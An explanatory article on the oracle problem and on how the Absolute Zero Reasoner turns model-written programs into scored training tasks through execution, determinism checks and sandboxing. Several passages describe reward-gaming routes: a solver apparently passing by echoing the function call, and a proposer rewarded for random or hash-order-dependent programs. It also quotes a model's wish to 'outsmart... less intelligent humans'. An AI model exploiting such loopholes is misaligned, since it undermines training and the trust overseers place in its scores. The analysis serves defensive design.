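# Computing Test Expectations by Running Model-Written Reference Programs

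## Where a test's expected value comes from

A software test has three parts: an input, the output that the program under test should return for it, and a comparison between that expected output and the actual one. To test a function that adds two numbers, a programmer might choose the input (2, 3), write down 5 as the expected output, and check that the function returns 5. Programmers have long used tests to find faults in code, and more recently researchers have used them to train language models. A model writes an answer, a machine tests it, and training makes such answers more or less likely depending on the result. This training needs far more tests than people can comfortably write, so in some systems a language model writes the tests as well. In several of these systems, the model supplies only a program and some inputs, and an interpreter, the software that executes code, runs the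 program on the inputs to obtain the expected outputs.

### The oracle problem

Of the three parts of a test, the expected output is the hardest to determine. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, notes that nearly four decades of research had brought many advances in generating test inputs automatically, but none that showed whether the output for a generated input was right. An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues trace the term "oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. McKeeman (1998) writes in *Differential Testing for Software* that "the ugliest problem in testing is evaluating the result of a test." Modern software needs tests because it is complex, but that complexity also makes it impractical to know the right results beforehand. With a randomly generated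 test, the tester often has to work by hand through the same tedious steps that the computer will carry out.

A tester can recognise a crash as a failure without knowing what the program is for because, as McKeeman observed, a crash is never the right answer. A wrong number is harder to recognise because it looks much like a right one.

Barr and colleagues treat an oracle as a function D that maps an observed behaviour a to true or false. They compare it with a "ground truth" G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. D is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour (G(a) implies D(a)). An oracle that is not sound accepts some wrong answers (false acceptance), and one that is not complete rejects some right answers (false rejection). Nobody has G except in trivial cases. A stored expected output with an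 equality check is about the simplest D there is, and one wrong stored value can cause both kinds of error, since the check rejects the right answer and accepts the matching wrong one.

### Tests as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded answers more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses only rewards that a machine can check. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a dataset holds pairs (x, y\*) of a task and its right answer, the model produces an answer y to x, and training maximises the average of a reward r(y, y\*). In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if y equals y\* and 0 otherwise. People normally compile the pairs, but in the systems discussed here a model does much of that work. A proposer writes the program and inputs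 from which a task is made, and a solver attempts the task and receives a score. One model can play both roles, as in Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero Reasoner. Whether one model or two are used, y\* is an expected output, so the oracle problem still applies.

### A person, a prediction or a run

A person is the oldest source of expected outputs. Someone who knows what a piece of software is for can apply expectations that nobody ever wrote down, and Barr and colleagues treat the human as the final source of such knowledge when automatic oracles fall short. However, people are slow and make mistakes. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment by Staats and others with Daikon, a tool that infers rules about a program's behaviour from its runs. Participants misclassified half of the incorrect rules. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a study of five language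 models on four benchmarks, concluded that someone still had to validate the expected outputs of generated tests, even when the models had received a description of the intended behaviour.

A language model can instead write the expected output itself, directly after the input. It then has to produce the result of a sort, a sum or a search as text, without running any code, and models have been weak at this. *Nexus* (2025) asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write tests from English descriptions, then diagnosed every incorrect test by hand. On six of seven benchmarks, between 80 and 91 percent of the errors were in the expected output and the rest were in the input. On the seventh, none were in the input. Choosing an input is evidently much easier for a model than working out the correct output.

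*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) measures more directly how often models give the right expected output. It counts only inputs on which all the available accepted solutions to a benchmark problem ran and agreed, where the right answer is least in doubt. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, stated the agreed output 44 percent of the time on one set of problems and 28 percent on another. The newer Qwen3.5-9B reached 59 and 50 percent. Every expected output was right in only about 3 to 12 percent of batches, depending on the model and the set.

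Larger and newer models probably do better than this. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), which covers GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.6-flash among others, 623 of 14,320 generated tests, a little over 4 percent, failed because of a wrong expected output. That count leaves out wrong expected outputs that reproduce a fault in the code under test, because those tests pass. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that expected outputs from language models tend to record what a program does rather than what it should do. In one study it reviews, tests that models generated from faulty code detected about 14 percent of faults, down from 25 percent.

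The remaining source is execution. A person or model supplies a reference program, whose outputs count as the right answers, and running it on any input gives the expected output. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, describes a design called TestChain in which one agent (a language model with a fixed job) chooses inputs and another calculates the outputs with a Python interpreter. Older test generators without language models, such as EvoSuite and Randoop, run the program under test and store the result as the expected output, which assumes the current code is correct. This assumption does little harm in regression testing, which only checks whether a later version behaves differently, but it matters much more when the stored value is used to judge whether an answer is correct.

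Running a program is exact and takes less compute than having a model predict the output, but the interpreter has no access to the requirement. A model that predicts an output from an English description at least starts from that description. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) had models write oracles from business requirements alone, with no source code or example outputs, and scored them separately for agreement with the requirement and with the program under test. The oracles agreed more closely with the requirement. An interpreter's output depends on the program and the input, so if the program is wrong, the output is wrong in the same way on every run.

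### The second largest value

Suppose a task asks for the second largest distinct value in a list of numbers, and the reference program returns `sorted(xs)[-2]`, the second-to-last item in ascending order. On [1, 2, 3] it correctly returns 2. On [3, 5, 5] it returns 5, but the right answer is 3 because the repeated 5 counts only once.

Running the program rules out an arithmetic slip, since `sorted(xs)[-2]` does return 5 on [3, 5, 5]. But running it, however many times, can't show whether it was the right program for the task. A solver that reads the task carefully might write `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, where `set` discards repeated values, and return 3. The test rejects that correct answer and passes a solver that makes the same oversight as the proposer.

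The two expressions disagree only when the largest value occurs more than once. Among lists of three whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100, that happens about 1.5 percent of the time, so most small collections of random tests don't expose the fault. With twenty random lists, the chance that at least one exposes it is roughly one in four. In those cases, if the solver must pass every test, a single wrong expected output causes a correct program to be rejected.

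Any two of the intended task, the problem statement and the reference program can differ. The intended task is what the writer had in mind, or what a competent reader would take the words to require. The problem statement describes the task in ordinary language, and the reference program is the code that produces the expected outputs. In the example above, the statement matches the intention, but the program departs from both. The statement can also be at fault. A teacher who wants the second-best mark in a class, counting ties once, may forget the word "distinct" and ask only for "the second largest value". `sorted(xs)[-2]` is then a defensible reading of what the teacher wrote, but not what the teacher meant. Even with the word "distinct", the statement doesn't define an answer for the list [5, 5], which has no second distinct value. The program still returns 5, so a test built on that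 output would enforce an answer that neither the intention nor the statement supplies.

Barr and colleagues find the same weakness in software documentation generally. Developers are more likely to write documentation than a formal specification, but they write it for human readers, and it is often partial and ambiguous. Execution guarantees only the step from the reference program to the expected output. If the program misstates the intended task, every value the interpreter derives from it is an accurate output of the wrong function.

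### From pseudo-oracles to puzzles

The idea of using another program to supply the answer is some forty years older than its use in training language models. Davis and Weyuker introduced the pseudo-oracle in 1981 to test programs that seemed untestable, which Weyuker later described as those "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". For example, someone who writes a program to find the ten-thousandth prime number usually has no independent copy of that number to check against. As Barr and colleagues explain the proposal, a different team writes a second version, or the same task is programmed again in a different language, and the tester runs both versions. The test on input x passes when f₁(x) = f₂(x), where f₁ and f₂ are the two versions. The oracle is called "pseudo" because the two versions can agree and both be wrong.

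McKeeman turned the comparison into an industrial method. At Digital Equipment Corporation, he and his colleagues randomly generated C programs at seven levels of quality, from strings of arbitrary characters to programs modelled on realistic code, and fed each one to several compilers. A difference in results marked a possible bug. The method uses cheap computer time to save people the work of calculating expected results. McKeeman cautioned that two compilers can produce different results and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some behaviour to the compiler's discretion. A tester therefore still had to examine each case that the system filed.

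In both methods, neither program is treated as more authoritative than the other, and a disagreement prompts an investigation. Muehlboeck and Henzinger, who apply the idea to software in operation, go a little further by describing a second program written to the same informal specification as an implicit specification of the first. A training system with a single reference program goes further still by always treating the reference as correct when the solver disagrees with it.

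In their 2015 survey of the oracle problem, Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concerned oracles that come from a formal specification and 245 concerned oracles derived from something else, such as documentation, an earlier version of the software or a second implementation. Another 76 dealt with general signs of failure such as crashes, and 56 with ways to manage when no automatic oracle exists. A model-written reference program fits most naturally among the derived oracles, though it is awkward that the same model may also have written the problem statement.

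Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, connected this line of work to training language models. They avoided mismatches between a problem's statement and its program by using programming puzzles, which have no statement. A puzzle is a checking function f, and a solution is a function g such that f(g(x), x) is true for the given input x. One puzzle from their system accepts a number c if c + 50000 equals 174653, and its solution returns 174653 − 50000. Another accepts only a palindrome that contains exactly 4,600 copies of each of three given words. They chose this format because English descriptions are ambiguous and hard to verify. Models could already write largely correct problems in English, but people still had to vet the descriptions and test cases.

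In their procedure, a language model sees a sample of existing puzzles and writes new ones. Filters remove those that are malformed or have trivial solutions. The model then makes 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, the interpreter runs every attempt with a time limit of one second, and up to eight correct solutions per puzzle go into the training data. To estimate what execution contributes, the researchers also prepared a comparison set without the correctness check. They trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small open model, on a million puzzle-solution pairs from OpenAI's Codex, and measured the share of 228 held-out puzzles that it solved at least once in 100 attempts. It solved 7.5 percent before this training, 21.5 percent after training on unchecked pairs, and 38.2 percent after training on checked pairs. The check removes wrong solutions, but it also drops any puzzle that no attempt solved,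 so some of the gain may come from a better selection of puzzles.

A puzzle of this kind cannot misstate its task, because f defines which answers are correct. But f may not express anything a person wanted. Haluptzok and colleagues warned that training on puzzles alone would likely damage a model's grasp of ordinary language, and they left open how to transfer the gains to writing code from English descriptions. If a puzzle came with an English description, f could be wrong by failing to match it.

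## How one proposed program becomes a scored task

A programming puzzle needs a checking function, which a person or model has to invent. Zhao and colleagues removed that requirement in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, released in May 2025. Its proposer writes an ordinary program and an input, and running the program gives the output. The system then hides one of these three items, and the solver has to supply it. The same model plays both roles and trains on its results in each. The "zero" in the name means that none of the training tasks come from people. The main experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B and its coding variant, both open models that have already learned from large amounts of text and code.

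### Three tasks from one triple

The basic unit is a triple (p, i, o) of a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i) from running p on i. In a deduction task, the solver gets p and i and predicts o. In an abduction task, it gets p and o and looks for an input that produces o. In an induction task, it gets example inputs and outputs and writes a program that must also fit examples it hasn't seen. Zhao and colleagues used this division to train a model. *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment* (2025) had divided code reasoning the same way a few months earlier to test models.

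One of their published examples replaces each number in a list according to a fixed table and adds up the results. With shorter variable names, the program is:

```python
def f(xs):
    table = {0: 2, 1: 3, 2: 1, 3: 0, 4: 4}
    return sum(table[x] for x in xs)
```

For the input [1, 2, 3], the replacements are 3, 1 and 0, so f returns 4. Zhao and colleagues present this function only as an induction task, but it works equally well for the other two task types.

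For a deduction task, the proposer would write the program and the input [1, 2, 3]. The interpreter would run the program and supply the output, 4. The solver would see the program and [1, 2, 3] and have to answer 4. A solver that overlooked the table and added the numbers would answer 6 and fail.

In an abduction task, the proposer and the interpreter do the same work as before, but the solver is given the program and the output, 4, and has to find an input that produces it. Both [1, 2, 3] and [4] are correct, because the system runs the program on the solver's input and compares only the outputs.

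For an induction task, the proposer doesn't write a program. It receives one that the system has already stored, then writes a set of inputs and a message to the solver. In the published example it wrote ten inputs. While reasoning about them, it also worked out all ten outputs, and every one was right. The system ignores such predictions and takes its expected outputs from the interpreter. The solver then sees the message and half of the pairs:

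- [0] gives 2
- [1, 2, 3] gives 4
- [4, 1] gives 7
- [2, 1, 0] gives 6
- [3, 0, 2, 4] gives 7

From the message in this example, the solver learns only that the function turns a list of integers into a single integer, and must find the rule. If the solver guesses that the function replaces each number and adds the results, these five pairs are just enough to determine the table. Let r₀ to r₄ be the replacements for 0 to 4. The list [0] gives r₀ = 2. The list [2, 1, 0] then gives r₁ + r₂ = 4, so [1, 2, 3] gives r₃ = 0. The two remaining lists give r₁ + r₄ = 7 and r₂ + r₄ = 5, so r₁ = 3, r₂ = 1 and r₄ = 4. The solver doesn't see the other five pairs, such as [1, 1, 1] with output 9, which help catch a program that merely lists the cases in the message.

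| | Deduction | Abduction | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer writes | f and [1, 2, 3] | f and [1, 2, 3] | ten inputs and a message, for a stored f |
| Interpreter adds | 4 | 4 | ten outputs |
| Solver sees | f and [1, 2, 3] | f and 4 | five pairs and the message |
| Solver answers with | an output | an input | a program |
| Answer is right if | it equals 4 | f returns 4 on it | it returns the expected outputs |

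### Growing a collection from one function

The system keeps its tasks in three buffers, one for each task type. The researchers supplied only one program, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Before training begins, the model writes new programs and inputs, using earlier triples as examples. At the start there are no earlier triples, so the identity function serves as the example. The interpreter runs each proposal, and the valid triples go into a seed buffer, where they can serve as examples for later proposals.

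This continues until the seed buffer holds four times the batch size, or 256 triples with a batch of 64 tasks per type. The system copies these triples into the deduction and abduction buffers. It then draws programs from the seed buffer and has the model write inputs and messages for them until the induction buffer is the same size. The model's weights don't change during this phase.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the model could have started without even the identity function. They also tried filling the seed buffer with problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Compared with starting from the model's own programs, scores on coding benchmarks were higher at first but levelled off at roughly the same point, and scores in mathematics were lower.

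### One training step

Each training step begins with proposals. For a deduction or abduction task, the system draws six triples at random from the matching buffer and puts them in the proposer's prompt, with an instruction to write something different. The prompt describes the job as designing an IQ test and requires a function named `f` that takes at least one input, returns a value, finishes within ten seconds and makes the reader keep track of several changes of state. It forbids random numbers, dates and file reads.

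The prompts also list criteria for a good task, and two appear to be swapped. The deduction prompt asks for an input that is hard to recover from the output, and the abduction prompt asks for an output that is hard to predict from the input. If this is a slip, it may affect which programs the model writes, but it can't make an expected output wrong, because that still comes from running the program.

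The interpreter runs `f` on the proposed input and records the output. If the proposal passes the admission checks, which reject programs that crash or give different results on a second run, the triple of program, input and output enters the buffer. Triples are stored even when the proposer earns no reward for them, so a trivial program can appear later as a prompt example. All stored triples are equally likely to be selected. Zhao and colleagues also tried favouring recent ones and saw signs of collapse.

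In one variant, meant to produce harder programs, the proposer had to use between one and three stored programs inside its new program. The model often wrote a function that only called the old one, which met the requirement without adding difficulty. The variant made no significant difference to results and was dropped.

The solving phase uses the valid tasks from the current step. If there are fewer than 64 of a given type, the system fills the gap with tasks from that type's buffer. It then builds each prompt by leaving out the part the solver has to supply. For deduction it gives the program and input, for abduction the program and output, and for induction half the pairs and the message.

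### Scoring the answer

If y is the solver's answer, the three rules are:

- deduction: y = o
- abduction: p(y) = o
- induction: y(iₙ) = oₙ for every tested pair (iₙ, oₙ)

For deduction tasks, the system evaluates the answer and the expected output as Python and compares their values, so `{1, 2}` and `{2, 1}` count as the same set. This may leave a loophole, because the published code for the check loads the program before evaluating the answer. A solver that just repeated the call `f([1, 2, 3])` would apparently pass, unless another part of the system rejected it.

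Zhao and colleagues give two slightly different rules for checking induction answers. Their task definition requires the solver's program to produce the right outputs for the hidden inputs, while their verification formula requires it to match all the pairs, including those in the prompt. The rules differ only for a program that fits every hidden pair but fails on a pair in the prompt.

None of these rules checks the solver's reasoning. In one published deduction task, the program returns True if a string begins with "code" and False otherwise, and the input is "cookie". A model trained from Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, gave one variable a value that appears nowhere in the program and reasoned that the condition for returning True was met, but still answered False. That answer is correct, so it counts as a success, even though a guess will often be right when only two outputs are possible.

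*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system called ExecVerify that deals with part of this weakness. ExecVerify records the interpreter's steps and turns them into questions about which statement runs next, or what value or type a variable has at a given point. The correct answers also come from execution, and the model earns part of its reward for matching them. However, ExecVerify scores each question separately, so a model can still earn credit for answers that contradict one another.

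### What the proposer and solver earn

To reward the proposer, the system first estimates how difficult its task is. The model attempts the task eight times as solver, and the solve rate s is the share of attempts that are correct. The proposer's reward is then:

- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s otherwise

A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, and one that it gets right four times earns 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. If all eight attempts succeed, the reward is 1 − 8/8 = 0, because the solver has little left to learn from the task. If all eight fail, the reward is also 0, because training has no successful attempt to reinforce.

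Zhao and colleagues say that this rewards tasks of moderate difficulty most. It does, partly because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. The reward is highest when exactly one attempt succeeds, but on a very hard task all eight will often fail, which earns the proposer nothing. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability q. The proposer's average reward is then (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸, where the subtracted term is the chance that all eight attempts fail. This average peaks at 0.65, when q is about 0.26. It is only 0.53 at q = 1/8, where the solver fails every attempt about a third of the time, and 0.07 at q = 1/100.

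The solver's reward depends only on its own answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the required format earns −0.5, and an answer with formatting errors earns −1. These penalties don't affect s, which counts each attempt only as right or wrong. A proposal counts as well formatted only if it yields a valid triple and passes the admission checks. A program that crashes is therefore a formatting error and earns the proposer −1, whereas a valid program that teaches the solver nothing earns 0.

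This trains the proposer to write valid programs before it can write useful ones. In *reproducing absolute zero*, a LessWrong post about a small reproduction, the proposer's reward was negative until the model learned the format, then rose to 0. The solver's accuracy fell at the same time. The author suspected that learning to format proposals had damaged the model's ability to format or solve other questions, and thought that longer training might repair it.

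The two roles are partly opposed. Among tasks with s between 0 and 1, each additional success for the solver lowers the proposer's reward. Zhao and colleagues saw this in training, where one role's reward often fell as the other's rose. They call the relationship only mildly adversarial because the proposer gains nothing from an impossible task. They also tried rewarding the proposer for variety, for example by measuring how much its program differed from the examples in the prompt, but saw no significant difference in performance.

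The reward for difficulty may also help explain a passage that Zhao and colleagues flag as a safety concern. While devising a function, the Llama-based model wrote that it wanted to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The wish to write a baffling function is unsurprising, since the model was prompted to write an IQ test and the reward is higher for tasks that the solver usually fails. But the prompt does not mention less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues concluded that such a system needs oversight even when people no longer write its tasks.

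### Training both roles together

After the solving phase, the system updates the model once, using 64 responses for each combination of the two roles and three task types, or 384 responses in total.

Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above a baseline, usually an average of other rewards, and less likely if it is below. A single average for all 384 responses would work badly here because typical rewards differ between roles. Suppose the average reward is 0.2 for proposals of deduction tasks and 0.6 for answers to deduction tasks, with equal numbers of each. The average over both is 0.4, so training would make even a typical proposal less likely, simply because proposals get lower rewards than answers.

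Zhao and colleagues therefore compute a separate mean μ and standard deviation σ for each of the six combinations. A response with reward r receives the adjusted score

A = (r − μ) / σ

and the sign and size of A determine how training changes the probability of that response. In the example, a proposal that earns 0.5 now lies 0.3 above its baseline, where a single average would have put it only 0.1 above. They call the method Task-Relative REINFORCE++, after an existing algorithm that uses one baseline for the whole batch. It is a compromise between that algorithm and GRPO, a common alternative that compares several answers to the same question. All six sets of scores still change the same model, so what it learns as a solver also affects the programs it proposes at the next step. The published runs repeat the cycle for 500 steps.

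### The program as its own problem statement

The second-largest-value example went wrong because the solver read a description that didn't match the program used to compute the expected outputs. This mismatch can't occur in a deduction task, because the solver receives the program itself and has to work out what it returns on the given input. If the program behaves the same way on every run, its output is the right answer by definition, even if its author intended something else.

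In the "cookie" task, for example, a comment at the top of the program describes it as checking whether a string contains given substrings, but the code only checks whether the string begins with "code". For "cookie", the answer is False either way. But "decode" contains "code" without beginning with it, so the description calls for True while the program returns False. In a deduction task on "decode", False would be the right answer, and the solver would have all the information it needed to work that out.

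In another published proposal, the code departs even further from the model's plan. The model set out to write a function that arranges a jumbled list into a grid and then recovers the original list. The code it wrote uses only the list's length, so any two lists of equal length produce the same output. The plan misdescribes the program, but the abduction task built from the program is sound because the solver can read the code and see what it does.

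Comments in a program can mislead or help the solver, but they don't change the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the proposer often used comments to explain its code, and tried removing them to make the tasks harder. Performance dropped significantly, and they left the comments in. They suggest that comments act as hints that make some otherwise unsolvable tasks solvable. By changing how often the solver succeeds, comments can also change s and therefore the proposer's reward.

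The same protection applies to abduction, where the solver also sees the program. It doesn't extend to induction, where the solver sees only a sample of the program's behaviour and a message whose contents the system doesn't constrain.

### Building the same tasks from existing code

A training system can also take its programs from existing code, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did in *CodeI/O* three months before the Absolute Zero Reasoner appeared. They collected about 810,000 code files and had a language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, rewrite each one as a function with clearly defined inputs and outputs. The same model wrote a short description of each function and a second program to generate its inputs. Running the functions on those inputs gave 3.5 million examples from about 455,000 files, split roughly equally between predicting an output (deduction) and predicting an input (abduction).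 The solver again sees the code along with the description, so an inaccurate description doesn't change the right answer. These programs are probably closer to what people actually write than those a model invents for its own training, but the collection is fixed and doesn't become harder as the solver improves.

The two systems also use execution differently in training. The Absolute Zero Reasoner rewards the solver according to whether its answer matches the result of running the program. Li and colleagues instead trained models to imitate worked answers by DeepSeek-V2.5. Execution showed that only about half of those answers were correct, but they kept the wrong ones. Removing the wrong answers lowered the average benchmark score slightly, about as much as cutting the data to a similar size without regard to correctness. Haluptzok and colleagues, however, had found a large benefit from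 removing wrong solutions to their puzzles. This may be partly because they tested their model on more puzzles of the same kind, whereas Li and colleagues tested general reasoning after further training on ordinary instructions.

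## Checking that a proposed program is repeatable, finite and safe to run

An output can serve as the right answer only if running the program again would give the same value. Suppose a program simulates rolling a die and returns 4 when the system computes the expected output. A solver that reads the code can't work out that the answer is 4, and another run would probably give a different number. The program also has to finish, or there is no output to store. Finally, the computer has to run it safely even though no person has read it.

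Random programs would be especially harmful in the Absolute Zero Reasoner because of how it rewards the proposer. The reward is highest, about 0.65 on average, when the solver succeeds in roughly a quarter of its attempts. If a program picks one of four values at random, even a perfect solver can only guess, and it will be right about a quarter of the time. The proposer would therefore receive close to the maximum reward for a task that teaches the solver nothing. Without a check, training would probably produce more and more such programs.

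### Three checks and a list of forbidden words

Zhao and colleagues describe three checks. First, the interpreter runs the program on the proposed input, and the program must return something without raising an error. Second, the system checks whether the program imports any forbidden modules. Third, it runs the program again and compares the two outputs. The module check only protects the computer if it happens before the program runs, so the released system may not follow this order.

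The published list has fifteen entries:

| Kind | Entries |
|---|---|
| Randomness | `random` |
| Dates and time | `datetime`, `time`, `calendar` |
| Processes and threads | `multiprocessing`, `subprocess`, `threading`, `pebble` |
| System access | `os.sys`, `os.path`, `os.environ`, `sys.exit` |
| Hashing | `hashlib`, `bcrypt` |
| Logging | `logging` |

The paper's text also mentions `shutil`, a module for copying and deleting files, which is missing from the list. The hashing entries are a little surprising, because `hashlib` always gives the same result for the same data. They are probably listed because a cryptographic hash scrambles its input so thoroughly that a solver couldn't realistically calculate it by reasoning or work backwards from it.

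The list catches some programs that would pass a comparison of two runs. A program that returns the current day of the week gives the same answer if run twice within a second, but a different one the next day. A program that reads the computer's settings may give the same answer every time on one computer but a different answer on another.

The list of banned words also excludes some repeatable programs. A program that finds the day of the week for a given date always gives the same answer, but in Python it would usually import `datetime` or `calendar`. Some versions of quicksort, a standard sorting method, use random numbers to decide how to split their input but always return the same sorted result. The proposer's prompt forbids the listed words "in any form, even in comments". If the filter applies that rule literally, it also rejects a harmless program with a variable called `time`.

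### What a second run can detect

Zhao and colleagues define a deterministic program as one that gives the same output on every independent run, for every valid input. No finite number of runs can establish this. They settle for two runs on the proposed input to limit computation.

Consider a program that returns its usual value with probability 0.99 and a rare second value with probability 0.01. It passes if both runs give the usual value or both give the rare one, which happens with probability

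0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802

The check therefore misses this program about 98 percent of the time. Ten runs would still miss it 90 percent of the time, and reducing the miss rate to below 5 percent would take 299 runs.

The second run is much better at keeping the rare value out of the stored answers. With a single run, the system would store the rare value once in 100 times, but with two runs, both must produce it, so the system stores it for only about one in 9,800 programs that pass. Such a program also earns the proposer very little reward, because the solver nearly always succeeds by giving the usual value.

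The program that picks among four values does much worse, because two runs agree only a quarter of the time and a rejected proposal earns −1. The proposer's average reward for such programs falls from 0.65 to about −0.59. So the check works best against the random programs that would otherwise earn the most reward.

All of these figures assume that the two runs are independent. In the published template, they aren't fully independent, because both calls happen inside one process, meaning one running copy of Python. In simplified form, the template is:

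```python
first = f(x)
if first != f(x):
    raise Exception("outputs differ")
repr(first)
```

The last line turns the output into text. Both calls run in the same process, so the check can't detect differences that appear only when Python restarts, such as a change in the order of strings in a set. Python places the items of a set according to a number called a hash, and by default a string's hash depends on a random value chosen when Python starts. A function that returns `list({"red", "green", "blue"})[0]`, the first colour in the set, can return "red" in one process and "blue" in another, but it passes because it returns the same colour in both calls.

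A solver can only guess which colour came first. If each guess has a one-in-three chance of being right, the proposer's average reward is about 0.63, close to the maximum. Unlike the four-value program, this one passes every time, so the reward could encourage the proposer to write more like it. How often the stored answer conflicts with a later run depends on how the system starts its processes. Copies of one running Python process share the same random value, but separately started processes normally don't. Running the two calls in separately started processes with different hash settings would catch many of these programs and add only a little computing time.

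Running the program in separate processes would miss a different fault, which the existing template can catch. If a function counts its own calls in a global variable and returns the count, it returns 1 and then 2, so the template rejects it. In two fresh processes, it would return 1 both times. Zhao and colleagues tried removing global variables because some of them gave away answers, but performance on the self-play tasks fell.

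The template doesn't catch every function that remembers earlier calls. This one contains a well-known Python mistake:

```python
def f(x, seen=[]):
    seen.append(x)
    return seen
```

Python creates the list `seen` once, when it defines the function, and reuses it in later calls. The first call, `f(1)`, returns [1]. The second call adds another 1 to the same list and returns it, so the comparison checks [1, 1] against itself. The function passes, and the template's last line gives [1, 1], although a single call in a fresh process returns [1]. If the system stores [1, 1], it will reject a solver that correctly answers [1]. Saving the first output as text before the second call would expose the difference.

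Another approach is to analyse the code without running it. *Verifying Determinism in Sequential Programs* describes a tool for Java, the Determinism Checker, that either verifies that a program is deterministic or issues a warning. In case studies covering 90,097 lines of code, it found 87 previously unknown errors, some in programs whose developers had looked hard for such problems. It also found all the nondeterminism that the leading run-based tools had detected, except in cases involving concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once. A tool that never approves an unrepeatable program has to reject some repeatable ones too. These rejections may be acceptable in a training system, where the proposer can write another program.

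### Outputs that never match themselves

The template can also reject a deterministic program. Python uses the special value NaN ("not a number") for undefined results such as infinity minus infinity. NaN isn't equal to anything, including itself, so a function that returns NaN on every run fails the comparison, and the system labels it nondeterministic.

Functions that return custom data structures can also fail the check. The proposer's prompt allows programs to define new classes, which are their own data types, and suggests structures such as trees and graphs. Unless a class defines how to compare its objects, Python treats two separately created objects as different, even if their contents are identical. A function that returns a tree without such a definition therefore fails the check, while one that builds the same tree and returns its height can pass.

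The label is wrong in both cases, but rejecting the programs makes sense. The system scores the solver's answer with the same kind of equality test, so it would mark even a correct answer wrong. Accepting these programs would require a different comparison for both admission and scoring.

### New inputs for a stored program

A program that has passed on one input may still behave randomly on another. For example, it might sort short lists but return the items of longer lists in whatever order a set produces. This matters for induction tasks, which reuse stored programs with new inputs.

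Zhao and colleagues write that each of those inputs goes through the full validation procedure, but their summary of the algorithm lists only a syntax check for induction. For deduction and abduction, it lists checks for syntax, safety and determinism. Skipping the module search may not matter much, since the stored program has already passed it, but skipping the second run could matter more.

Suppose the stored program returns a rare wrong value one time in 100 on each of ten new inputs. If the system runs the program once on each input, the chance that at least one of the ten expected outputs is wrong is 9.6 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). One wrong value can make the system reject a correct program. If the system runs the program twice on each input and discards the task when the two outputs for any input differ, it discards about 18 percent of these tasks, but only about 0.1 percent of the remaining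 ones contain a wrong value.

Abduction has a related problem because the system runs the program on whatever input the solver proposes, but the admission check covered only the proposer's input. If the program behaves randomly on the solver's input, it may return a different output during scoring, even if the solver's answer is valid.

### Programs that may never finish

Some programs run forever, and no general test can always tell in advance which ones will. Alan Turing's 1936 work on computability led to this result, now known as the halting problem. Suppose a function `halts(p, i)` could always correctly determine whether program p would finish on input i. We could then write a program d that takes a program p, calls `halts(p, p)`, and loops forever if the answer is yes or stops if it is no. When d runs on itself, it runs forever if `halts(d, d)` returns yes and stops if it returns no.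 The answer is wrong either way, so no such function can exist.

A training system doesn't need such a general test, because it only has to check whether a program finishes on a particular input. For example, one program halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that this program finishes for every positive whole number, but starting from 27 it reaches 1 after 111 steps, so 27 is a suitable input for a deduction task.

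In practice, the system uses a time limit. It stops and rejects any program that exceeds the limit, whether the program would have run forever or finished a second later. The prompts in the Absolute Zero Reasoner call for programs that finish within ten seconds on a modern processor, including those the solver writes in induction tasks. Each training step can include 128 new programs for deduction and abduction. If each took the full ten seconds, running them all once in sequence would take more than 21 minutes.

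An instruction in a prompt can't stop a running program, so the system that runs the code needs to enforce its own time limit. Whether a program is admitted then depends partly on the computer. A program might take nine seconds on one computer and twelve on a slower or busier one, so a ten-second limit would admit it on the first and reject it on the second. If that limit covers both calls in the determinism template, a program that takes six seconds per call would also be rejected.

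If a program that runs close to the time limit is admitted, the system might later reject a correct answer to an abduction task because the solver's input takes slightly longer to run than the proposer's. Limiting the number of steps a program executes, instead of the seconds it takes, would give the same decision on every computer that runs the same version of Python, but counting the steps would slow the programs down.

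### Running code that nobody has read

A list of forbidden words is mainly useful against programs that do damage by accident. A model trained on ordinary software may write code that deletes temporary files or starts other programs, because ordinary software often does. The list removes the obvious cases but can't guarantee that the remaining programs are safe.

For stronger protection, developers run untrusted code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. A sandbox typically blocks access to the network and to the training system's files. It also limits memory, processor time, the number of processes and the amount of output, so that one faulty program can't use up resources that others need. The system can delete the environment afterwards. Zhao and colleagues took parts of their code runner from an existing Python executor and recommend services that run code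 remotely, such as E2B, as a safer choice.

The solver's programs need the same isolation as the proposer's, since a model wrote both. Isolation also protects the scores if the program under test cannot access the stored answers or the code that compares them.

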